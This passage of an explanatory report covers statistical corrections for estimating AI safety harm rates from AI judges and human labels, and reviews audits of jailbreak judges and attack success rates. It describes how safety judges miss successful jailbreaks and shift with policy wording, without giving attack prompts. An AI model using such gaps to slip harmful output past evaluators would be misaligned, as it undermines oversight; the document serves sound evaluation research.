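The error from using a wrong J is zero when the true rate is 50% and grows as the true rate approaches 0% or 100%. If the evaluators borrow a J of 0.30 and the correct value is 0.35, they estimate a true harm rate of 2% as −6%.

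### AI labels as explanatory variables

Besides estimating an average, an evaluator may want to use the judge's verdict to explain another variable, for example to test whether harmful conversations last longer than harmless ones. The estimand is then the coefficient on the true label, and errors in the judge's labels bias the estimate. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, study whether a bootstrap can correct that bias. In their setting, the researcher has many records with AI labels and a smaller outside sample that shows how often the AI errs.

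The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws whole records, fails. It uses the same AI labels to generate the artificial outcomes and to analyse them, so it never reproduces the effect of a wrong label. Christensen and colleagues instead propose a "coupled-label" bootstrap:

1. For each record, draw an artificial true label and an artificial AI label together, so that false alarms and missed cases are as common as in the outside sample.
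2. Generate an outcome from the artificial true label, using the fitted regression and a randomly rescaled residual.
3. Regress the new outcomes on the artificial AI labels.
4. Repeat, and use the shift in the coefficient to correct the original estimate and its interval.

A simpler version treats the existing AI labels as true and adds new errors to them. Christensen and colleagues prove that this version generally gets the bias wrong when the true label is related to the other covariates. The coupled version doesn't have this problem, but its coverage can still be inaccurate in finite samples, so they add two adjustments, one for uncertainty in the estimated error rates and one for samples in which almost all labels are the same. In simulations modelled on data about wages and remote work, these adjustments substantially improved the coupled version's performance.

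The theory assumes that misclassification is small, with an error rate that shrinks like 1/√n. The running example is far from that, since 62% of the flags are false alarms. Suppose harmful conversations truly last 10 minutes longer than harmless ones, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to length. A regression on the judge label then gives a difference of 3.8 minutes. The analytic correction that Christensen and colleagues use as a benchmark raises this only to 6.1 minutes, because it estimates the bias from the 3.8-minute coefficient, which is itself much too small.

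### Rare harms

None of these simulations combines a 2% harm rate with a random human-read sample, and none tests exact, score or Bayesian intervals under those conditions. For human labels alone, no simulation is necessary, because the number of harmful transcripts among 400 follows a binomial distribution and we can add up the probabilities. The table compares four nominal 95% intervals at a true rate of 2%:

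| Interval | Result if 8 of 400 are harmful | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.63% to 3.37% | 89.5% |
| Score (Wilson) | 1.02% to 3.90% | 95.4% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.87% to 3.90% | 97.1% |
| Bayesian (Jeffreys prior) | 0.95% to 3.74% | 92.6% |

A sample with too few harmful transcripts gives an estimate that is too low, and because the normal approximation calculates the standard error from the observed rate, the interval is also too narrow. If people find only 4 harmful transcripts, the interval ends at 1.98%, just below the true rate. The score interval includes every rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that rate rather than the observed one. The exact interval excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as far in the same direction as the observed count would have a probability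 of at most 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. The Bayesian interval contains the middle 95% of the posterior distribution.

The other three intervals have no such guarantee, and their coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes, because the number of harmful transcripts is a whole number. If the true rate were 1.95%, the normal interval from a sample with 4 harmful transcripts would contain it, and coverage would be about 95%.

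For rarer harms, the normal interval usually misses the true rate. If the true rate were 0.063%, the published figure from OpenAI's coding test, about 78% of samples of 400 would contain no harmful turn. In those samples, the estimate and its standard error would both be zero, so the interval would contain only zero. Its coverage therefore could not exceed about 22%. The exact interval for a sample with no harmful turns runs from 0% to 0.92%.

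A corrected estimate has the same weakness when the sample contains no missed harm, which happens about 45% of the time in the running example. In those samples, the post-stratified estimate averages 1.8% instead of 2.0%, and its estimated variance omits the part due to missed cases, which is normally about 15% of the total.

The effect on coverage is moderate. The nominal 95% interval has about 92% coverage when the sample contains 19 flagged transcripts (the average number) and the pool's flag rate is treated as exact.

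The more efficient stratified sample, with 138 flagged and 262 passed transcripts, is more vulnerable to undercoverage, and its intervals contain the true rate about 90% of the time. Reading more flagged transcripts makes that part of the estimate precise, so missed harms account for about two-thirds of the remaining variance. In the 58% of samples without a missed harm, the typical estimated standard error is 0.20 percentage points, compared with a true value of 0.33, and only about 83% of the intervals contain the true rate. Samples with one or two missed harms have much wider intervals, which nearly always contain it.

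A safer method is to calculate a separate exact interval for each stratum. If each interval has 97.5% coverage, both contain their true harm rates at least 95% of the time, so weighting and adding their limits gives an interval for the overall rate with at least 95% coverage. Suppose people find 52 harmful transcripts among the 138 flagged ones and none among the 262 passed ones. The normal interval for the overall harm rate runs from 1.4% to 2.2%, while the combined exact interval runs from 1.4% to about 3.8%.

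## Tests on data that people had already labelled

In a simulation, the judge's errors follow whatever rule the researcher chose. Real judges may miss one kind of harm almost every time, or flag every answer that mentions a weapon. Researchers can test corrections against real errors if they have a dataset that people have already labelled in full. The test has four steps:

1. Run the judge on every item and calculate the answer from all the human labels. This answer counts as the truth.
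2. Draw a small random sample, keep its human labels and hide the rest.
3. Apply the correction to the visible human labels and the judge labels.
4. Repeat with new samples and compare the results with the answer from step 1.

This design slightly raises the intervals' coverage. The visible labels are part of the full dataset, so an estimate tends to fall closer to the full-data answer than to the rate in a wider population. With 10% of the labels visible, a nominal 90% interval from the human labels alone should contain the full-data answer about 92% of the time.

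Step 2 also guarantees random selection, the condition that evaluators are most likely to break. Good coverage in such a test is therefore no evidence of good coverage when evaluators choose which cases to read. In the running example, if they read 400 flagged transcripts, the judge's average error in that sample would be 62 percentage points. Untuned PPI would subtract this from the flag rate of 4.74% and give a harm rate of −57%. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) warn in *AutoEval Done Right* that their intervals may be invalid when the labelled cases are not a uniform random draw. They also derive versions for samples with a different mix of inputs.

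The examples with visible labels and those with hidden labels come from the same collection, so the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. A new attack could change those mistakes, and a test that hides labels at random can't measure how a correction would then perform.

### Unsafe answers and toxic comments

The study by Shen and colleagues is the only one in this section that uses safety data. They took answers by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels, and estimated the share of unsafe answers. Their main judge was Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it a list of 19 kinds of harm and instructed it to pass answers that only explain or warn about them.

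The tests compared constrained maximum likelihood with leading alternatives, such as tuned PPI, over 1,000 repetitions. If the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n, the reduction of about 9% is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. When labels were scarce, the version with several confidence levels reduced the error by more than 30%, which is equivalent to having about 43% more. The alternatives also use the judge, so these figures don't measure the saving over human labels alone.

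Shen and colleagues measured bias, variance and mean squared error, but not coverage, so their experiment doesn't test whether a nominal 95% interval for the share of unsafe answers contains the true share 95% of the time.

They also used Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with human toxicity labels. Here the estimand is the error rate of a small AI classifier, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, rather than the share of toxic comments. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges the same comments, and each disagreement counts as a suspected classifier error. The judge sees the classifier's verdict, with a warning that it may be wrong. If the verdict still influences the judge, it will repeat some of the classifier's errors and therefore miss them. The constrained method gained about as much as on SafeRLHF, and the version with several confidence levels reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23%.

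One of the competing methods was stratified PPI, which Fisch and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Shen and colleagues implement it, the analyst sorts the judged pool by the judge's confidence in its own verdicts and divides it into equal strata, three in these tests. The analyst then applies tuned PPI with a separate weight in each stratum and averages the results. People can read the same number of cases from each stratum, or more from strata where the outcome seems to vary more. For the second option, the number of readings in a stratum is proportional to

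√(f(1 − f))

where f is the average probability of harm that the judge assigns there. If the averages in three strata are 2%, 10% and 50%, this rule divides 400 readings into about 60, 130 and 210.

The rule can waste people's reading time. If the judge is 99% sure of every verdict in a stratum and flags half of the cases, the average probability is 50%. The rule then gives that stratum the highest priority, even though people would find almost nothing to correct if the judge's confidence is justified. When people read the same number of cases from each stratum instead, the stratified version of the constrained method still had a clear advantage on SafeRLHF, but the differences on Jigsaw were smaller.

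The constrained method can perform poorly when harms are rare. Shen and colleagues simulated a true rate of 1%, with 10,000 judged cases, 100 human labels, and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 99%. The method's estimates averaged 1.8%, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 7.7 percentage points, whereas the 100 human labels alone would have a typical error of 1.0 point. About 37% of such 100-label samples contain no harmful case and so provide no information about the judge's sensitivity. At a true rate of 2%, the method did slightly better than human labels alone, with a typical error of 1.2 points instead of 1.4.

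### Votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. Its data can be used to test coverage, although they don't concern safety.

Chen and colleagues used votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair. The estimand is the share of votes for Claude, which was between 45% and 52%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. In each of 1,000 random splits, the correction used 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49, and the judges' verdicts on the rest. The nominal coverage was 90%:

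| Method | Measured coverage | Average width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | from 0% to almost 100% | not compared |
| Tuned PPI and maximum likelihood | close to 90% | 27 to 30 |
| Untuned PPI | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |

The design partly explains why the uncorrected intervals do so well in some cases and so badly in others. Each pool contains 90% of a single set of votes, so the judge's average hardly changes from one split to the next, and its interval contains the true share either almost always or almost never. GPT-5.2 had near-perfect coverage for the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where its errors happened to cancel. GPT-4o-mini had 0% coverage for the same pair, and both judges had 0% for the comparison with Qwen3. An evaluator with only the judge's verdicts could not tell these cases apart.

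Tuned PPI passes this coverage test, but the experiment doesn't show that it saves any human labels. The usual formula, applied to 41 to 49 votes alone, would give 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the corrected ones.

Boyeau and colleagues did find a saving in a larger set of 16,000 votes on 20 models. They estimated a strength ζ for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which chess federations also use to rank players:

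probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^(ζ_A − ζ_B))

This is a logistic regression, so the general version of PPI applies. The results are averages over 250 random splits. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, tuned PPI increased the effective sample size by 20% to 25%, so 200 human votes with the judge gave about the same precision as 240 to 250 without it. Across all the judges that Boyeau and colleagues tried, the gain was 20% to 35%. They describe their 90% intervals as calibrated, and these were narrower than the intervals from human votes alone.

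A single user's vote is a noisy reference label because two people may disagree about the same pair of answers. Even an excellent AI judge can't predict such disagreements, which limits its correlation with the votes and therefore how much human labelling it can save. Trained readers applying a written safety policy might agree more often, and a good judge could then save more of their work.

### Image classifiers and protein models

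In another test, Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used each classifier's confidence in its own answers instead of a separate judge. An overconfident classifier's confidence would overstate its accuracy, but the correction subtracts the overstatement measured on the labelled images. The effective sample size rose by about 50%, and untuned PPI did about as well as tuned PPI.

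The weight mattered much more in a test on proteins. The dataset contained laboratory measurements for 536,962 pairs of mutations in one protein, and the task was to estimate how well seven AI models predicted them. An eighth model supplied the inexpensive labels. Tuned PPI again increased the effective sample size by about 50%, but untuned PPI was less precise than using the visible measurements alone. When the eighth model was mediocre, tuned PPI still gave a gain of about 10%. When its labels were uncorrelated with the measurements, tuned PPI put almost no weight on them, so they did no noticeable harm.

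### Generated texts as additional data

Byun and colleagues tested whether AI-written texts help when the analyst already has AI labels for the real ones. GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the new texts. They estimated regression coefficients in four tasks, none of which used data about safety. Two tasks examined how cautious wording and words such as "we" relate to the politeness of online requests. The third concerned headlines about climate change, and the fourth related the topics of bills in the US Congress to their sponsors' ideology.

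They fitted both a logistic and a linear regression for each task, with 200 trials of each. Their combined method had the lowest mean squared error in all eight cases and narrower intervals than its competitors in seven. At the smallest label counts, the error fell by more than half, and at best the method saved more than half of the human annotations. Adding the generated texts consistently gave better results than using only GPT-4o's labels for the real texts. A version of tuned PPI with the same generated texts gained nothing from them in five of the eight cases, so the benefit depends on how the analyst combines the data. Estimates from the generated texts alone were badly biased.

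Byun and colleagues report valid coverage in every task. With 200 trials, the standard error of a measured coverage near 95% is about 1.5 percentage points, so a modest shortfall could go undetected. If using different prompts for texts with and without human labels caused a bias, it was too small to make coverage invalid in these tasks.

### Thirty product searches

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human-labelled shopping searches with 60,000 judged by an AI to estimate the average share of the top four results that are relevant to the search. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, tuned PPI reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points.

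Since the variance shrinks like 1/n, the 30 labelled searches became worth

30 × (4.45/3.50)² ≈ 48

searches without a judge. The judge labels cost $946, or about $51 for each of the 18 additional searches. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86 points, which is worth 10 more searches, for $79.

Divekar found that 3,000 judged searches gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000, so most of the larger bill was unnecessary. The formula for tuned PPI also predicts this, with standard errors of 3.51 points for 3,000 searches and 3.50 for 60,000. At the same price per search, the smaller pool would have cost about $47.

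The measured bias was 1.04 points for human labels alone, 0.70 with Sonnet and 0.29 with Haiku. These differences are probably due to chance rather than to the judges, because an average of randomly chosen human labels is already unbiased. Divekar does not report coverage for these estimates.

Divekar also ran a check outside the dataset, using 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels to rank three versions of a working search system. An experiment with real customers confirmed the order. The judge's uncorrected scores had been too high for all three versions and could not distinguish them. This is encouraging, but a random guess would rank three versions correctly one time in six.

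### Measured savings and the theory

With a very large judged pool, tuned PPI multiplies the value of each human label by 1/(1 − ρ²). We can reverse this formula to find the squared correlation between judge and reference labels that would explain each measured saving:

| Test | Value of one human label | Squared correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boyeau and colleagues: image classifiers | 1.5 | 0.33 |
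| Boyeau and colleagues: protein models | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Boyeau and colleagues: chatbot votes | 1.2 to 1.35 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Divekar: Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| Divekar: Claude 3 Haiku | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Byun and colleagues: best case | more than 2 | more than 0.5 |

For regression coefficients, the relevant correlation is between the contributions of the human and AI labels to the estimated coefficient, not between the labels themselves.

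These correlations are plausible for imperfect judges. For chatbot votes, we can also predict the saving from the judge's error rates. The sensitivities and specificities that Chen and colleagues report imply squared correlations between 0.02 and 0.22. With a judged pool nine times as large as the human sample, each human vote would be worth between 1.02 and 1.25 votes used without the judge. The upper end agrees with the savings that Boyeau and colleagues measured, but in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the gain would be only about 2%.

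The error rates are uncertain because each pair comes from only 41 to 49 votes. For example, the reported rates for GPT-5.2 imply that it preferred Claude to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59% of comparisons, while users did so in 49.6%. Yet the uncorrected interval nearly always contained the true share in the experiment, which would almost never happen with a gap that large.

The formula also explains why Byun and colleagues found the largest gains when few texts had human labels. With a squared correlation of 0.5, each human label is worth about 2 human labels used alone when very few of the texts have one, but only 1.33 when half of them do.

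At a harm rate of 2%, the judge in the running example would save about as much as the image classifiers did. At 0.5%, it would save less than any judge in the chatbot test by Boyeau and colleagues, where the votes split much more evenly.

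## Audits of AI safety judges

Evaluators often apply the same judge to a new model, a new attack or a revised policy, which may change its error rates. Several audits from 2026 measured these changes. They matter most when evaluators reuse human labels from an earlier test. A fresh random sample of human labels corrects for them, and a poor judge then only widens the confidence interval.

### Harm category and evaluated model

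Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested how well leading models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Their judge takes three scores from GPT-5.4-mini, for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content, and reports a success only if all three are high enough. Members of the team labelled 600 responses themselves, and the judge agreed with 89.0% of the final labels. Its errors varied with the subject and the model:

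| Responses | False alarms | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| Biology | under 3% | 33% |
| Cybersecurity | under 3% | 11.4% |
| Chemistry | 7.6% | between 11.4% and 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | under 3% | 23.0% |

Suppose evaluators have human labels only for cybersecurity and use them to correct an AI judge's results on a biology test in which half of the attempts succeed. If the judge's specificity is 98% in both subjects, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a success rate of 38% instead of 50%.

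The missed successes also affect which jailbreaks the leaderboard counts as "universal", meaning that the judge reports success on at least 75% of a subject's 72 requests. If a jailbreak always worked in biology, the judge would report success on only 67% of requests on average. If the misses were independent, that jailbreak would reach the threshold in about 9% of tests.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that similar error rates across models keep the comparisons valid. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 support this. The other labelled responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only labelled model in the main results. The rest of the main results are for three newer models, Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for these the argument depends on the judge's error rates not having changed.

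The team chose 400 of the 600 responses to balance those the judge had flagged with those it had passed. Such a sample distorts estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the analyst weights it. In the running example, an unweighted sample of 200 flagged and 200 passed transcripts would give a sensitivity of 99% instead of 90% and a specificity of 62% instead of 97%.

### Attack type

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for responses that four open models gave under five methods of attack, including simply asking the harmful question. They compared the labels with the verdicts of four specialized judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

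People read only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They considered 1,437 of these (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. For the main comparison, the team balanced harmful and harmless responses within each combination of attack and model, which left 2,746 responses.

On this balanced set, the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so 57% corresponds to a Youden's J of only 0.14. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on direct questions was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing the flagging threshold didn't help much. JailJudge scored a random harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

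Schwinn and colleagues' conclusion that safety judges perform close to chance in adversarial tests is too broad, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the obvious refusals, which judges classify easily. The audit also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. Still, if the four judges' errors had been unrelated to StrongREJECT's, this selection would not have lowered their accuracy. The poor results therefore suggest that the judges and StrongREJECT make some of the same mistakes. When three of the judges were all wrong, the fourth's accuracy was as low as 17%. Such dependence violates the independence assumption behind methods that use several judges and no human labels.

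The team also corrected reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people uphold. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful cases the judge missed. In the running example, it gives 4.74% × 38% = 1.8%, slightly below the true 2%. Precision also depends on the harm rate, so evaluators can't apply the precision measured on one attack to another. If the harm rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the same judge's precision would fall from 38% to 13%.

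### Judges that almost never report success

A judge can agree with others on most responses and still miss nearly every successful attack. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, using the same instructions. The main comparisons and extensions used four sets of 900 responses. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of Gemma 3 12B's responses as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labeled 179 as compliance. Llama's labels still matched those of the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of these responses, but a judge that always answered "refusal" would have matched on 71.6%.

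Two other small judges had the same problem. On the responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, the eight judges' compliance rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The share of responses that were not refusals varied much less in relative terms, from 38.4% to 61.4%.

People rated 99 responses from Qwen and 89 from Gemma. Bin Safi had sampled them by Gemini's verdicts and weighted the results:

| Responses from | Human compliance rate (95% interval) | Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same items |
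|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.1% (22.0% to 32.2%) | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28.2% (18.8% to 40.8%) | 14.9% |

The reference judge therefore seems to miss many successes as well. The intervals are wide partly because the weights are very unequal. Each sampled Gemma response that Gemini classified as a refusal represents about 36 responses, so changing one human label would move the estimate by four percentage points. The 89 ratings carry about as much information as 33 equally weighted ones.

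A judge that never reports success has a Youden's J of zero, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives no estimate and tuned PPI uses only the human labels.

A judge's sensitivity can also vary greatly between attacks. Among Qwen responses that Gemini labeled compliant, Qwen3-8B also labeled 8 of 10 compliant in one attack family but only 2 of 26 in another. A single correction for both families would be biased.

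Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge gives each verdict. This takes no extra work, and it is an obvious warning if one judge never gives a verdict that other judges gave 179 times. The counts can't show which judge is right or reveal successes that all the judges miss.

### Wording and content of the policy

A judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested five judges on AI agent transcripts from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two collections with human safety labels. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on 500 transcripts and the other four judges on 200 to 245. Each judge received the same safety policy in different wordings, which three annotators had certified as having the same meaning. The study measures how stable the verdicts are, not how accurate they are.

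Some judges gave different verdicts even when the prompt was identical, so Weng and colleagues subtracted this rerun noise:

| Judge | Verdicts that differ on reruns | Additional changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none |

Moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond rerun noise. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts across the five judges, almost always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues say that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but their figures show much stronger responses to meaningful ones. They also rate GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and an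 equivalent policy. Rewording caused no changes beyond rerun noise for this judge, so that noise could explain the 31%.

Changing the wording between the human-read sample and the judged pool has the same effect as updating the judge. If the new wording made the judge in the running example flag an extra 3.6% of transcripts, untuned PPI would give a harm rate of 5.6% instead of 2%. Evaluators can't count on changes in opposite directions cancelling out. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe.

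Changing the policy's meaning is a different problem, because the correct answers change too. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges on three datasets with human labels: 779 items in four languages, 194 English items about recent events or slang, and 1,000 responses to unsafe requests. Removing the safety definition from the judge's instructions changed average accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The judges apparently relied on a notion of safety they had already learned.

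The team then changed the definition. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and another treated even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On the multilingual dataset, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. When the judges sorted the items into "class 1" and "class 2" under the same rules, with no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many verdicts, so they could follow the new rules better than their safety verdicts suggested.

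Information about the transcript had more effect when it was new to the judge. Explaining the recent events and slang raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.06. Similar explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual items, many of which the judges probably understood already.

Differences in study design may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the large response to a lenient policy. Weng and colleagues filled half of their main ASSEBench sample with cases where strict and lenient human labels differ, so many verdicts should change with the policy. Their policies also moved a general threshold, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed the treatment of particular topics.

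If a stricter policy changes 15% of the correct labels from safe to unsafe but the judge changes only 5% of its verdicts the same way, its average error shifts by ten percentage points. Old reference labels can't measure this shift because they record violations of the old policy.

### What evaluators have to repeat

The remedy depends on what has changed since people read the transcripts:

| Change | What happens to the old reference labels | Remedy |
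|---|---|---|
| The judge or the wording of its instructions | They remain correct | Run the new version on the same human-read transcripts |
| The evaluated model, the attacks or the mix of harm categories | They remain correct but describe a different population | Have people read a random sample from the new test |
| The meaning of the safety policy | Some become wrong | Have people relabel the transcripts under the new policy |
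| Nothing, but the judge's verdicts vary on reruns | They remain correct | No new reading, but the interval is wider |

Random variation in a judge's labels can leave the average almost unchanged. In Bin Safi's audit, three runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed on 12.1% of the Qwen responses, but the compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. The variation still weakens the correlation between judge labels and reference labels, so more human labels are needed to reach the same precision.

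Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, provide counts from which we can calculate this loss. One annotator labelled 1,040 responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and found 48 successful attacks. The team applied eight automatic evaluators to the same responses. The last column below applies the formula for tuned PPI, 1/(1 − ρ²), to their counts for five of them, assuming an unlimited judged pool:

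| Evaluator | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Value of one human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes/no | 9 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 2.7 |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 2.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 1.04 |

Given a random human-read sample, 400 labels would be worth about 1,180 with the first evaluator and 418 with the last.

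Without a correction, the choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison. The human labels gave similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. After adjustment for multiple tests, only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant. The bias formula for group comparisons implies that a single correction shared by both models would leave these gaps in place.

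A judge can also bias a comparison between two systems when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first system, and 76% and 84% on the second, the expected success rates from its labels are 60% and 46%.

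All eight evaluators in the study by Wan and colleagues agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 successes, so the disputed responses would make a good stratum to sample more heavily.

### Disagreement among human readers

All these corrections treat the reference label as the truth, but readers sometimes disagree. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

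kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge in the running example agrees with the reference labels 96.9% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.52, because both sets of labels are nearly always "harmless" and would often match by chance.

Timm and colleagues had two people label a fifth of their 600 responses and found a kappa of 0.80. In Bin Safi's audit, pairs of readers agreed on 85.0% of 40 Qwen responses and 78.9% of 38 Gemma responses, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.70. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 labels from hired workers and agreed with 95% of the labels on whether the response was harmful.

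These figures come from samples with many harmful or borderline cases and may not be good enough when harm is rare. Suppose two readers make independent errors and are equally accurate on harmful and harmless transcripts. If half of the transcripts are harmful, a kappa of 0.80 means that each reader is right about 95% of the time. If only 2% are harmful and the error rates stay the same, a single reader would label about 7% of transcripts harmful, and kappa would fall to about 0.24. A majority vote of three such readers would label 2.8% harmful.

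Readers would probably do better than this on ordinary traffic, because most harmless transcripts there are easy to recognize. But the example shows that reader errors can be as large as the quantity being measured. PPI does not remove these errors, because it corrects the judge toward the readers' labels.

Relabelling only the disagreements can also favour the judge. Timm and colleagues had people relabel every case on which the judge and the original human label disagreed, without showing them the earlier verdicts. This can correct the original labeller's mistakes where the judge was right, but not mistakes that both made. The 89.0% agreement, which uses the revised labels, may therefore be somewhat too high. Relabelling a random sample of the agreed cases as well would reveal shared mistakes.

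### What an attack success rate measures

Readers can also agree with each other while answering the wrong question. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automatic evaluator.

The borrowed criteria define success differently. A list of refusal phrases counts every response without such a phrase as a success, so an obviously joking news story can count. Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news, but for weapons and hacking they counted steps toward the goal even if the steps might not work. The threshold on a numerical scale also affects the success rate. From one set of harm scores between 1 and 5, they obtained 4.6% when counting scores of 3 or more and 1.3% when counting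 only 5s.

Bin Safi measured how decisions about unclear cases affected Claude Opus 5's labels. Some responses explained the opposite of the harmful request, such as how to protect card data instead of how to steal it. Classifying these as evasions rather than refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. Together with a rule for empty responses and a final reconciliation of the labels, this change raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%. A report that counted every non-refusal as a success would have shown a large increase for the same responses.

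The prompts need scrutiny too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers such prompts gets a high "attack success rate" without doing much wrong.

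Two success rates may refer to different estimands even with perfect labels and suitable prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate in effect counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second used a single response per prompt. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%.

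If a prompt counts as a success when the judge flags any of its responses, false alarms become more likely with each added response. A judge with 97% specificity and independent errors will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 78% of the time. To correct the resulting success rate, people must determine whether any of the 50 responses to a prompt is harmful. Reading only one response per prompt gives reference labels for the harm rate of single responses, which is a different estimand.

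### The case for a written policy

None of this requires a definition of harm that everyone accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that, where a regulation or company policy governs a system, experts can decide whether each response violates it. People who consider the policy too strict or too lenient can still understand the resulting violation rate, and can have the same transcripts relabelled under another policy.

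A written policy also helps readers settle recurring disputes. In Bin Safi's audit, the ruling on protective answers raised agreement among three AI judges on contested items from 49% to 74%. Instructions for human readers can include such rulings, with examples. The evaluators should make these rulings during a pilot and finalise the policy before the main labelling, as Wan and colleagues did. Otherwise they might choose the ruling that gives the result they prefer. In Bin Safi's audit, the final reconciliation alone added 8.2 points to the non-refusal rate, and it took place after the direction of an earlier bias had been disclosed.

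Training can't give annotators every kind of knowledge. The annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could judge whether computer code was likely to work, but not always whether a historical claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Timm and colleagues asked readers without subject expertise whether a response was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess. Their labels can therefore support a claim about compliance, but not about whether the instructions would work. If the policy prohibits only instructions that would work, the readers have to include experts who can judge whether they would.

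A policy can still be a poor definition of safety, and a confidence interval can't be used to detect that. But trained readers are an adequate standard for estimating how often a model violates the policy if they apply the same written rules to a random sample of transcripts and the evaluators measure how often the readers disagree. Only a random subset of the transcripts needs a second reader to estimate that disagreement.

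## A published safety evaluation worked through: SysAdmin

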